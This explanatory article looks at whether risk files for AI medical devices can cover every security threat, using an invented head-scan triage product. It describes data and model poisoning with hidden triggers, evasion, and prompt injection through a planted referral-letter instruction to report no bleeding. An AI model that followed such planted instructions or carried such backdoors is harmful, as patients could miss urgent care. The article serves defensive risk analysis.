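# Finding all significant AI security risks for the risk file of a regulated product

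## Risk files, threats and the AI product used as an example

A risk management file contains a manufacturer's records of the ways a regulated product could cause harm. For each risk the manufacturer has identified, the file holds an estimate of how serious it is, a decision on whether it is acceptable, the controls (design changes, protective features, warnings) and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. The practice is most developed for medical devices, whose makers mostly follow ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), an international standard known in the field as ISO 14971. Its clauses follow the order of the work: a plan, risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk control, a judgement on all the residual risk taken together, a review before the product goes on sale, and the collection of information from production and use afterwards. ISO requires manufacturers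 to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level, so two careful companies can judge the same risk differently.

When the product contains AI, the risk file also has to cover deliberate attacks on the model, its data and its inputs. These are harder to list than mechanical failures because people keep inventing new ones, and nobody can confirm just by reading a finished file that it covers every important attack.

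A team writes the risk file. In its guidance on applying the standard, ISO (2020) gives examples of who takes part: a risk management owner, engineers, clinical experts, manufacturing and supply-chain staff, regulatory and quality staff, service engineers, and whoever handles complaints after sale. Outside consultants can do some of the work. The examples include no security tester and nobody who trains models. An "engineer or scientist" could be either, but a manufacturer that staffed its team straight from ISO's table might end up with no one who thinks like an attacker. ISO also treats the risk management plan as a living document and expects the manufacturer to keep collecting information even after it has sold the last device.

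The file's outside readers can keep the product off the market, and they judge it mainly from what the manufacturer wrote down. In the United States, the reader is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers see parts of the file in the manufacturer's application. In the European Union, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Auditors later check whether the company works the way its records suggest. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends a security risk management report with the evaluation methods, the controls, a conclusion on residual risk, and traceability. Traceability means links that let a reviewer follow a threat from the threat model through the risk assessment to the test results. The threat model is the documented analysis of the product's parts, data flows and possible attackers.

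### The scan-triage product

Take an invented example, the scan-triage product. It is hospital software that examines head scans as they leave the scanner, moves those that seem to show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list, and drafts a report for the radiologist to correct and sign. It has four parts:

- An image classifier, which gives each scan an urgency score. The manufacturer took a pretrained model from another company and trained it further on head scans.
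- A cloud service, which retrains the classifier every three months on scans and signed reports that customer hospitals send back.
- A language model, which drafts the report from the classifier's score, the referral letter and the patient's earlier reports.
- A link to the hospital network, which brings in the scans and letters and carries the drafts back.

Most of this is ordinary for medical AI. FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,357 entries at the end of September 2025, and 1,039 of them were in radiology (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a study from the US research organisation MITRE). The language model is less typical. Chase and colleagues found that manufacturers had not yet widely adopted such models inside devices.

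They also distinguish "locked" models, which learn only during development, from "adaptive" ones, which keep learning in use and whose changes may not each be checked against a fixed test set. The scan-triage product is somewhere between the two, because each release is locked and tested by the manufacturer before shipping, but the data used to build the next release comes from outside the company.

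### From threat to harm

ISO defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under the EU's AI Act, harm to fundamental rights such as privacy counts too. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exists when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Security analysis adds two concepts that come before the hazard. A threat is a way in which someone could compromise the product, deliberately or through carelessness, and a vulnerability is the weakness that the threat exploits.

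For the scan-triage product, the threat might be an intruder on the hospital network who alters scans on their way to the classifier. The vulnerability would be that the software accepts images without checking that they came from the scanner. The classifier then scores a scan of a bleeding brain as routine, so the scan drops down the list. The patient waits four hours while the bleeding continues, and is left with permanent brain damage.

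Software makes it confusing to say which part of that story is the hazard, because a wrong line on a screen does not directly injure anyone. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, treats incorrect information as an element in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard, and reports that many companies therefore use a narrower definition of "hazard". One such definition, which the institute recommends, is the external behaviour or failure of a device that contributes to harm. Under that definition, the wrongly ranked scan is the hazard, the missing check inside the software is one of its causes, and the patient's four-hour wait is the hazardous situation.

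The chain matters for completeness because many threats can lead to one hazard. A control early in the chain, such as checking where each image came from, stops only the threats that depend on forged images. A control late in the chain, such as a rule that a radiologist looks at every head scan within the hour, helps against every threat that leads to the hazard, including those that nobody identified.

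### Faults and adversaries

Safety analysis developed around machines that break. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper by the British standards body BSI, lists structured methods from the field's history, and these are still in use. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis examines the effects of each component's failure, one component at a time. A hazard and operability study considers what happens if part of a process deviates from its design.

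These methods work best on random faults, such as a failing memory chip, where past failures give a usable probability. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, both fail together about once in 1,000,000, which a manufacturer might well accept. But an attacker who knows about both safeguards can disable them together, so multiplying their failure rates no longer gives the probability that both fail. Ordinary misuse, such as a tired radiologist clicking the wrong scan, is less regular than chip failure, but the radiologist is not trying to cause harm. An attacker looks for the weakest point and looks again after the manufacturer has fixed it.

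FDA holds that neither historical data nor modelling can quantify the likelihood of a security incident, so it recommends that manufacturers instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a vulnerability. It advises them to assume that the hospital network is hostile, with an adversary who can alter, drop and replay traffic. If a penetration tester (someone hired to break in) succeeds once, the manufacturer should expect real attackers to succeed more easily as the device ages. Before sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a lower exploitability rating for the product's whole life.

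FDA also wants the safety and security assessments done separately but connected, partly because a control for one kind of risk can create a risk of the other kind. For instance, an automatic logout that protects patient data could lock a radiologist out during an emergency.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the security of AI systems, still defines a cybersecurity risk by the size of the loss and the probability of the incident. A manufacturer that sells in both North America and Europe may end up using an exploitability score where a European reader expects a probability. That seems workable as long as nobody reads the score as a frequency.

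### Attacks on the model, its data and its inputs

The most useful definitions of attacks on AI come from the same draft standard and from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST. Neither lists every attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports a count of more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 and presents its terms as a starting point.

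*Data poisoning* means tampering with the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. CEN-CENELEC also includes tampering with data that the system retrieves while in use. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall and usually lowers its measured accuracy, but targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen cases. For example, someone who can slip scans into the scan-triage product's retraining pool could teach the classifier to rank any scan with a particular small mark as routine, while its test results stay normal.

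In *model poisoning* the attacker changes the model itself, typically its numerical parameters. The pretrained model inside the scan-triage product could arrive with such a hidden behaviour. Retraining may not remove it, because Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks built to survive further training of a model's last layers on clean data. The clinical result would be the same missed bleeds, but the manufacturer could inspect all its own data and find nothing wrong.

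In *evasion*, the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model. The attacker adds a small disturbance, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong output. For example, the classifier could score an altered head scan as routine, and a radiologist would then open it hours late, even though the bleed was still plainly visible.

*Model extraction* means querying a model to learn how it is built or to reproduce it. It does not harm patients directly, but an attacker with a good enough copy can develop evasion attacks in private and then use them on the real product. Chase and colleagues note that some attacks serve only to prepare for other attacks in this way.

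In *membership inference*, the attacker also uses queries, but to find out whether a particular patient's data was in the training set. If the manufacturer trained part of the product only on stroke patients, confirming that someone's data was used for that part reveals their diagnosis. Nobody receives the wrong treatment, so this disclosure counts as harm only under the wider EU notion of harm.

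*Prompt injection* affects language models because they take in instructions and the material they work on as the same kind of input. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in material the model will read later, such as a referral letter with an added instruction to report no abnormality.

*Supply-chain compromise* reaches the product through the supplier of its pretrained model, software libraries or cloud services. It overlaps with model poisoning, so a file can reasonably list one attack under either name. It differs in scale, because one compromised update goes to every customer. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, which affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. For the scan-triage product, a similar attack could put a tampered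 classifier into every hospital that uses it at the next quarterly update.

All of this runs on ordinary software with ordinary flaws, such as coding errors, weak passwords and outdated components. An attacker who can log in as an administrator and switch off the urgency flags does not need to add subtle noise to an image. Both CEN-CENELEC and Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave conventional security to other documents, so a manufacturer that worked only from lists of AI attacks would miss these flaws.

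### One entry, from threat to residual risk

Here is how one threat to the scan-triage product might look in the file. The product, test figures and ratings are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone at an outside clinic hides an instruction in a referral letter, telling the language model to report no bleeding |
| Vulnerability | The language model cannot reliably tell text it should summarise from instructions it should follow |
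| Hazard | A draft report that omits a bleed |
| Hazardous situation | A radiologist signs the draft at the end of a long shift, and the ward relies on it |
| Harm | Late surgery, with permanent disability or death |
| Rating before controls | Severity: highest level. Exploitability: high, since any referring clinic can send a letter |
| Controls | (a) A filter removes text that a human reader could not see. (b) A conventional program blocks any draft that omits bleeding when the classifier scored the scan as urgent. (c) The radiologist must open the images before signing |
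| Test of controls | Testers attached 400 letters with planted instructions to scans that showed bleeding. Without controls, 92 drafts omitted the bleed; with (a) and (b), 3 did |
| New risks from the controls | A false alarm from the classifier blocks a correct draft, and the radiologist writes the report by hand |
| Rating after controls | Severity: unchanged. Exploitability: low |
| Residual risk | Acceptable under the manufacturer's criteria, with a warning in the instructions for use, a review of drafts that hospitals report as wrong, and a repeat of the test whenever the language model changes |

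The severity rating does not change, because the controls make a missed bleed less likely but no less dangerous. The figure of 3 drafts in 400 comes from testing the product with 400 instructions that its own testers thought of. An attacker can keep trying others, so the figure is not a probability of harm.

The entry also contains a mistake. Suppose the three bad drafts all came from scans in which the classifier had also missed the bleed, so control (b) had nothing to compare the draft with. If such misses happen by chance, "low" may be fair. But an attacker who can alter both the scan and the letter can make both failures happen together, as with the two safeguards earlier. A reviewer who notices this can ask the manufacturer to raise the rating or add a check that does not depend on the classifier.

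### Three senses of completeness

That reviewer had an entry to work from. People mean three different things when they call a risk file complete, and it helps to separate them before asking what happens when the entry is missing.

A file is *complete against a list* when the manufacturer has considered every entry in a chosen threat catalogue, which is a published list of known threats or attack techniques. For the scan-triage product, the list might be the seven attack classes above plus a catalogue of ordinary software flaws. A file is *complete against a system description* when the manufacturer has considered every part and every data flow in a model of the product, here the four parts and the connections between them. Anyone with the list or the model can check either kind of completeness item by item.

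Neither guarantees the other. An analyst who uses the diagram to ask how data could be corrupted may miss membership inference, which corrupts nothing and uses only the product's normal outputs. An analyst who works from the list may mark prompt injection as covered after dealing with referral letters, and forget that the language model also reads earlier reports. Both analysts can miss whatever the diagram leaves out, such as a remote-support tool that a hospital contractor installed on the same server.

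*Complete in fact* means that the risk file omits no significant risk of the real product. Patients need this, but nobody can check it directly, because that would require comparing the file with a separate list of all the real risks.

A missing entry in a risk file is harder to catch than a wrong one. A clinician can dispute a wrong severity, a tester can show that a control fails, and an incident in one hospital can reveal that a rating is wrong. None of these checks works on a threat that nobody recorded, and the usual paperwork checks miss it too. The traceability that FDA asks for can show that every recorded threat has a control and every control has a test, even when other threats are missing from the file. ISO includes a clause headed "Completeness of risk control", but risk control begins with the risks that someone has already identified.

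Use in hospitals can reveal a risk missing from the file, but it may not do so when the risk is an attack on the AI. Like any classifier, the one in the scan-triage product will make some errors, and it will miss some bleeds even without an attack. If an attacker causes another miss, the hospital will probably record it as an ordinary error, and the manufacturer will have no particular reason to look for a gap in the file.

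## What laws and standards require the file to cover

No law that applies to the scan-triage product requires its risk file to be complete in fact. Lawmakers and standards bodies have set weaker tests, and a manufacturer can pass most of them while a real attack is still missing from the file. These matter most for the scan-triage product:

| Text | What the manufacturer must do | Position in December 2026 |
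|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, clause on hazards | Identify and document "known and foreseeable hazards", in normal and fault conditions | Voluntary, but most device makers follow it |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Annex I | Identify and analyse "known and foreseeable hazards" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |
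| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Make the system resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance | Same date |
| US device law, section 524B | Maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are cybersecure | In force since March 2023 |

ISO 14971, the Medical Device Regulation and Article 9 of the AI Act require manufacturers to identify hazards or risks, so an auditor can check the file against them. Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets requirements for the product itself and does not use the word "foreseeable". If an attack that nobody had predicted defeated a manufacturer's classifier, the manufacturer could argue that it had still met its obligations under Article 9. That argument is weaker under Article 15(5), but it has some force because the article also requires technical solutions "appropriate to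 the relevant circumstances and the risks", and what is appropriate depends partly on what the manufacturer should have expected.

### What ISO 14971 checks, and what it leaves unchecked

The hazard clause of ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list hazards, based on the intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse and the features of the device that affect safety. For each hazard, the manufacturer must then consider the reasonably foreseeable sequences of events that could lead to a hazardous situation.

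Attacks mostly belong to the second stage. Every maker of a diagnostic classifier knows that it might mistakenly rank a scan with a bleed as routine, so that hazard will be in the file whether or not anyone on the team has thought about attackers. Deliberately altering a scan is another way to cause the same hazard. A file can therefore list every hazard but omit all the attacks that could lead to them. The manufacturer can't treat attacks as someone else's responsibility, because the standard's scope includes risks related to data and systems security.

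The clause headed "Completeness of risk control" comes much later in the process. Under it, the manufacturer reviews its risk control work to make sure that it has considered the risks from all *identified* hazardous situations and finished all the control activities. Suppose the file for the scan-triage product contains 60 hazardous situations, but the team never thought about someone poisoning the retraining data. The file still passes if the reviewer confirms that the team dealt with those 60. A team that searched less thoroughly would pass sooner because it would have fewer entries to close.

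The review before the product goes on sale covers whether the team carried out its plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether the company has a way to collect information from production and use. It doesn't include a search for entries missing from the risk file. The closest requirement is in the clause on information from production and use, under which the manufacturer must consider whether previously unrecognised hazards or hazardous situations have appeared. By then the product is in hospitals, where an attack can be mistaken for an ordinary classifier error.

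This is understandable, since no auditor could compare the list with all the real risks. The same structure is now entering AI law. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, also has a clause headed "Completeness of risk control" after the evaluation of residual risk. It takes its definition of the risk management file directly from ISO 14971.

### Reasonable assurance in the United States

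Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The scan-triage product qualifies because of its cloud service. Its manufacturer must give FDA a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale, and maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security. It must supply patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also provide a software bill of materials, an inventory of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

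The inventory is the easiest of these to check for completeness, since a reviewer can compare it with the software. It is less helpful for the AI, because an ordinary inventory would list the library that runs the pretrained classifier but probably include nothing about the images the supplier used to train it.

"Reasonable assurance" is less than complete security, and the duties to monitor and patch make sense only if vulnerabilities will turn up after the manufacturer finishes its analysis. FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, the day after a new quality management rule took effect. That rule incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, which includes risk management throughout its requirements. A US manufacturer therefore has a legal duty to manage risk, even though the guidance contains only recommendations.

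FDA allows any alternative approach that satisfies the law, but its recommendations may be less optional in practice. Jung and Son maintain in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a 2026 comparison of Korean, US and EU documents, that manufacturers have to comply with the relevant guidance to get their products authorised. One of them is a regulatory consultant who has prepared submissions in all three places, so this is probably a fair description of what applicants experience.

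The guidance covers more products than section 524B does, including software devices with no network connection and devices that need no application before sale. It defines the "medical device system" to include the hospital network, other connected devices and the servers that deliver updates, because an attacker who compromises any of them can make the device unsafe. A file that aims to be complete against a system description therefore needs a diagram that includes them. The manufacturer of the scan-triage product, for example, can't leave out the hospital's image archive on the grounds that another company built it.

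FDA has settled less about what the file should contain on AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices gives examples of attacks on models, but it was still a draft on 7 March 2026, the cut-off date for Jung and Son's comparison. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which invites comment but sets no requirements. The binding US test is still the general one in section 524B.

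### The EU AI Act and the 2026 amendment

Article 9 requires the manufacturer to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, then estimate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer must also evaluate other risks found through monitoring after sale. A company that already has a risk process under other EU law may combine the two, so a device maker can extend its ISO 14971 file instead of starting a second one.

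The two lists would not match exactly. Article 9 covers fundamental rights, so its list would include membership inference. But Article 9 is narrower in another respect, because it concerns only risks that the manufacturer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design and development, or by providing adequate technical information. For example, the manufacturer of the scan-triage product could do little about a hospital employee with full rights to the image archive who deletes scans before the product receives them. ISO 14971 has no such exclusion, so it would be a mistake for a manufacturer to use Article 9 to trim its existing file.

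Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause a mistake, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of model flaws. It doesn't name prompt injection, which a manufacturer would have to treat as an input designed to cause a mistake. The article also concerns unauthorised third parties, and a radiologist with a valid login who deliberately manipulates the urgency scores doesn't obviously count as one. Article 9 can cover this case as misuse, because CEN-CENELEC notes in prEN 18228 that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional and can come from any relevant type of user. It is harder to describe an attacker at an outside clinic who hides text in a referral letter as a user, though that attacker is clearly a third party.

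None of this applies to the scan-triage product yet. The AI Act was originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed this to 2 August 2028. Until then, the duty to analyse attacks on a medical device in the EU comes from the Medical Device Regulation, which covers information security in general terms.

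The amendment treats machinery differently, removing machines and their AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules, as Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* explains. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Social Europe argues that this leaves machine makers without an equivalent set of AI rules in the meantime, giving the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The Machinery Regulation does require protection against the corruption of safety-related software, so it addresses attacks to some extent. But if two companies built on the same pretrained image model, one for head scans and one for forklift brakes, only the first would have a date for complying with Article 15(5).

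Medical devices did not get the machinery exemption. The amendment includes a mechanism for handling overlaps between the AI Act and device law, so the exact requirements could still change before 2028. It seems safer for a device maker to plan for Articles 9 and 15 as they stand, since ISO 14971 and FDA already call for most of the analysis.

### The draft European security standard, step by step

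Article 15(5) gives no method. The method is supposed to come from the draft standard on AI security that CEN-CENELEC put out for public enquiry in May 2026, numbered prEN 18282. Here are its steps, with a poisoned retraining pool in the scan-triage product as the example:

1. **Circumstances and assets.** The manufacturer describes the scope and operating context of the system and lists what needs protection. The assets here include the pool of returned scans and signed reports. Relevant circumstances might include a night shift with one radiologist on duty, when a wrong ranking is likely to go unnoticed for longer.
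2. **Vulnerabilities.** The manufacturer identifies the weaknesses specific to AI. The cloud service accepts scans from customer hospitals and has no independent way of confirming the diagnosis attached to each one.
3. **Threats.** Someone with access at one hospital adds scans that carry a small mark and a false "no bleeding" report. The manufacturer links this threat to the vulnerability and to the measures against it.
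4. **Relevant risks.** The manufacturer decides which cybersecurity risks are relevant, whether it can accept them, and how they connect to the controls in the wider risk process.
5. **Measures.** For each attack class, the manufacturer works through measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. It might limit how many training scans one hospital can supply, look for repeated marks, and keep the previous classifier ready to restore.
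6. **Testing.** The manufacturer tests resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, stating how much it assumes the attacker knows. Changes over the product's life trigger further tests, so a quarterly retraining would be an obvious occasion.
7. **Documentation.** The manufacturer records the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, along with the instructions for use.

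prEN 18282 combines two of the senses of completeness from the previous section. Its asset list is in a *normative* annex, which a company has to follow to claim compliance. Its examples of threats and vulnerabilities are in an *informative* annex, which is only advisory. An assessor can therefore go through the assets one by one, but will have to use more judgement about the threats.

Linking vulnerabilities to threats also helps find omissions, because a vulnerability with no threat, or a threat with no vulnerability, suggests that something is missing from the other column. This check can't find an attack that is missing from both columns. For example, if nobody at the company knows that a small mark can act as a trigger, "unverified diagnoses in the retraining pool" may appear in the file only as a data quality problem.

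The step of selecting relevant risks needs more scrutiny than the others, because a team can drop an inconvenient threat there before it reaches the safety file. The team can reasonably exclude attacks that don't apply to the product, such as prompt injection against a classifier with no text input. But a reviewer who sees only the relevant risks can't tell whether the team considered and rejected an attack or never thought of it.

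The draft says little about language models. It has separate provisions on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the main attack classes, but only a single subclause of about a page on threats to generative models. CEN-CENELEC defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but the manufacturer would probably need a good deal of material from other sources to cover the part of the scan-triage product that drafts reports.

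CEN-CENELEC also sets out principles for reading the draft. One is that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible, so the stated aim is appropriate resilience, with no guarantee against every attack. Another allows a manufacturer to use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. Both are reasonable, but they mean that an attack that succeeds after sale won't by itself show that the manufacturer failed to follow the standard. The argument will be about whether its analysis was good enough at the time.

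### Where the European drafts stand

Both European drafts entered public enquiry, when national standards bodies and other interested parties can comment, on 7 May 2026. In Germany, comments closed on 15 July for prEN 18282 and on 11 November for the bilingual version of prEN 18228, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from June 2026, lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18228. As of early December 2026, a manufacturer can therefore use either draft as a guide but can't claim compliance with a finished standard.

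prEN 18282 may be published without another round of corrections. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the organisations can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and comments received during the enquiry then wait for the next version. It describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure to meet urgent demand. If a hospital security team noticed in June 2026 that the draft omitted an important attack, the first published edition might omit it too.

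A published standard gets its main legal effect only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it can do so after reviewing whether the text accurately reflects the AI Act. Authorities then assume that a manufacturer following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. The first AI Act standard to provide this presumption was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives its date of application as 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that the presumption covers only Article 17, on quality management, so it does not extend to the risk file.

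If the Commission cites prEN 18282 in the same way, a file will in practice count as complete if it meets that standard. An authority could still challenge a file that omitted a well-known attack, but it would first have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

Checklists are likely to strengthen this tendency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a technical report in preparation that includes a checklist for AI risk management. A checklist would help a small manufacturer with no security staff, but an assessor could easily treat it as the whole assessment.

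### Getting security risks into the safety file

CEN-CENELEC designed prEN 18282 to support the overall risk management process described in prEN 18228, not as a separate risk management system. The manufacturer is supposed to use prEN 18282 to find AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then consider the results in the overall process. In that process, the manufacturer works from intended purpose and foreseeable misuse to hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, estimates the risks, and decides what to do about them.

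prEN 18282 defines a cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption to the AI system, and a note to the definition adds harm to an organisation. CEN-CENELEC limits prEN 18228 to risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks faced by organisations. Someone therefore has to restate each cybersecurity risk as a risk to people before it goes into the risk file.

Model extraction can be left out of the risk file even when the security and safety analyses are both competent. Security analysts would record a copied classifier as a serious loss of confidential information, but safety analysts would find no patient with a wrong result. The entry will be lost unless someone writes down that the copy helps an attacker prepare evasion attacks.

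Device makers in the United States have had guidance on this handover for longer. AAMI, an American standards organisation for medical technology, published TIR57, an advisory technical information report, in 2016 and ANSI/AAMI SW96, a standard that contains requirements, in 2023. Both describe a security risk process that has the same stages as ISO 14971, runs alongside the safety process and exchanges information with it. A security risk that could hurt someone goes into the safety analysis. Security controls have to go there too, because one like the automatic logout mentioned earlier can create a safety problem while solving a security one.

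Keeping two processes has a cost in duplicated work, but it gives each team a reason to record risks that the other would discard. Jung and Son adapt a diagram from TIR57 in which security risks and safety risks only partly overlap, and they use it to criticise the way regulators have set things up. They compared ten documents, two from Korea, four from the United States and four from the European Union, reviewing them independently with a common framework and reconciling their differences by discussion. All three jurisdictions protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and device functions. They differ in what they want from the manufacturer:

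- Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety relies on a checklist of minimum items, and the applicant must justify any item it treats as inapplicable. The checklist guideline introduces the idea of "AI security" without specifying its elements. A separate guideline on generative AI recommends identifying the threats unique to it.
- FDA puts more weight on the development process and on a threat model of the particular device.
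- EU device law requires general safety and performance, and guidance interprets security through the ISO 14971 process.

Under Korea's approach, a file is complete roughly when it covers every item on a list, and under FDA's, roughly when it covers everything in a description of the system. The EU approach is the hardest to classify because the manufacturer has to show that the risk is acceptable but has more freedom in how to show it.

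Jung and Son's main criticism is that a process built around patient harm tends to filter out attacks that mostly affect data, services or the system as a whole. An AI-specific threat may get low priority before sale and be noticed only afterwards, if at all. This seems right for large data thefts and for the copied classifier above, but their own cases support it less well. In 2019, for example, FDA and Medtronic warned about insulin pumps whose settings an attacker could change by radio, although they had no confirmed report of an injured patient. ISO 14971 covers foreseeable harm even if no patient has been injured, and a pump that delivers the wrong dose is a clear example.

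The comparison is also limited to documents. Jung and Son did not examine any manufacturer's risk file or interview the people who write such files, so they can explain how the filter might work but not how often it removes something important. They propose managing safety and security as distinct processes within one quality system, linked in both directions wherever a security event could affect safety. They present this as an idea to test and call for research on whether it improves responses to incidents.

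### Does a published attack make a risk foreseeable?

Nearly all of these tests depend partly on what a manufacturer should have known. Suppose a university group publishes an attack on a chest X-ray classifier, in which a faint added pattern makes the software miss pneumonia. The group had full access to the classifier's parameters, and nobody has used the attack in a hospital. It isn't clear whether the maker of the scan-triage product now has to include an equivalent attack in its file.

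The manufacturer has some decent arguments against this. The word "reasonably" must exclude something. The experiment used another company's model, on another part of the body, with access that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. Researchers also publish about 60 papers a week, going by the count of 11,000 mentioned earlier. The manufacturer could also cite prEN 18228, where CEN-CENELEC notes that the "state of the art" does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage".

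The state of the art, as prEN 18228 uses the term, does not by itself justify leaving a published attack out of the analysis. It means the accepted level of technical capability and good practice, which the manufacturer takes into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. It therefore affects how much protection a product needs. A manufacturer can reasonably decline to install an experimental defence, but a published attack works for anyone who reads the paper, even if the attack is still experimental.

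The wording of the tests also favours including a risk in the file. ISO 14971 covers "known *and* foreseeable" hazards, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act uses the same pair but adds "reasonably" before "foreseeable". Once an attack method is published, somebody knows about it, so a manufacturer that leaves it out has to argue that the risk to its particular product was neither known nor foreseeable. Article 15(5) names broad classes of attack, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, so a company can hardly claim in 2028 that it could not have foreseen them. It might still argue that it could not have foreseen a particular variant, such as a trigger mark that survives retraining or an instruction hidden in an image instead of a letter.

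FDA says a manufacturer should assess a known vulnerability in its own product as a reasonably foreseeable risk if the design leaves it partly or wholly unmitigated. This doesn't quite settle whether the file must cover the technique in the X-ray paper, because a technique that works on someone else's model isn't yet a known vulnerability in this one. The manufacturer would have to try it or explain why it wouldn't transfer. The scan-triage product starts from a pretrained model that other companies can presumably buy too, so "the attacker would need the parameters" is a weaker argument than it would be for a model built entirely in-house.

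EU product liability law has a closer precedent, although it deals with compensation after an injury and not with risk files. A producer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge, regardless of industry practice, provided that the knowledge was accessible when the product went on the market. The Advocate General's example of inaccessible knowledge was research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. A paper on attacking medical classifiers, in English and free to download, is much easier to access. A court need not read "reasonably foreseeable" in Article 9 the same way, but a manufacturer that ignored such a paper would be taking a risk under both laws.

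Much of the dispute goes away if the manufacturer separates recording an attack from building a defence against it. Considering the X-ray attack and explaining in a paragraph why it is or isn't plausible for head scans takes perhaps a day. Retraining the classifier to resist it could take months and might reduce its accuracy on ordinary scans. The objections about cost and immaturity apply mostly to building defences. The file also doesn't need 60 new entries a week, since most papers describe variants of attacks already in it, and a team can assess those together.

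Reasonable people will still disagree about how closely a published target has to resemble the product, and how many weeks a manufacturer should have to react to a new paper. But if the file records why the team rejected the X-ray attack, a reviewer can challenge that reason without having to think of the attack first. For example, if the team rejected it because an attacker could not get the parameters, a reviewer who knows that the pretrained model is on sale can dispute the decision.

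## Why no list of threats can be proved complete, and how to estimate what is missing

A manufacturer can show that a risk file is incomplete by finding one serious attack that isn't in it, but no observation can show that the file is complete. Herley (2016) makes this point about the security of systems in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A successful attack proves that a system can suffer a bad outcome, but a year without attacks doesn't prove that it never will, because the bad outcome may just not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and even that doesn't show that the password is safe.

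Because completeness can't be proved, security teams usually choose a goal they can check, such as including every threat in a catalogue. An auditor can confirm that the risk file does this, but that proves the file complete only if the catalogue contains every significant threat to the real product, and nobody has shown that for any catalogue. Even an accurate system description leaves the same gap, because an analyst can consider every part of the system and still miss an attack on one of them.

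### Why more work doesn't close the gap

People give several reasons why the gap stays open, and some are better than others.

No list of threats can be proved complete, mainly because nobody knows in advance all the properties that a secure system needs. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2013, researchers published a proof that seL4 keeps secrets from programs that aren't entitled to them. The proof took 200,000 lines for a kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes, appeared about four years later. The proof covered only the information flows specified in it, and timing wasn't one of them. Easier proofs wouldn't have helped, because somebody has to state a property before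 anyone can prove it.

The weakness already existed in 2013, and only people's knowledge of the possible attacks grew. The distinction makes little difference for a risk file, since a team can't list attacks it doesn't know about.

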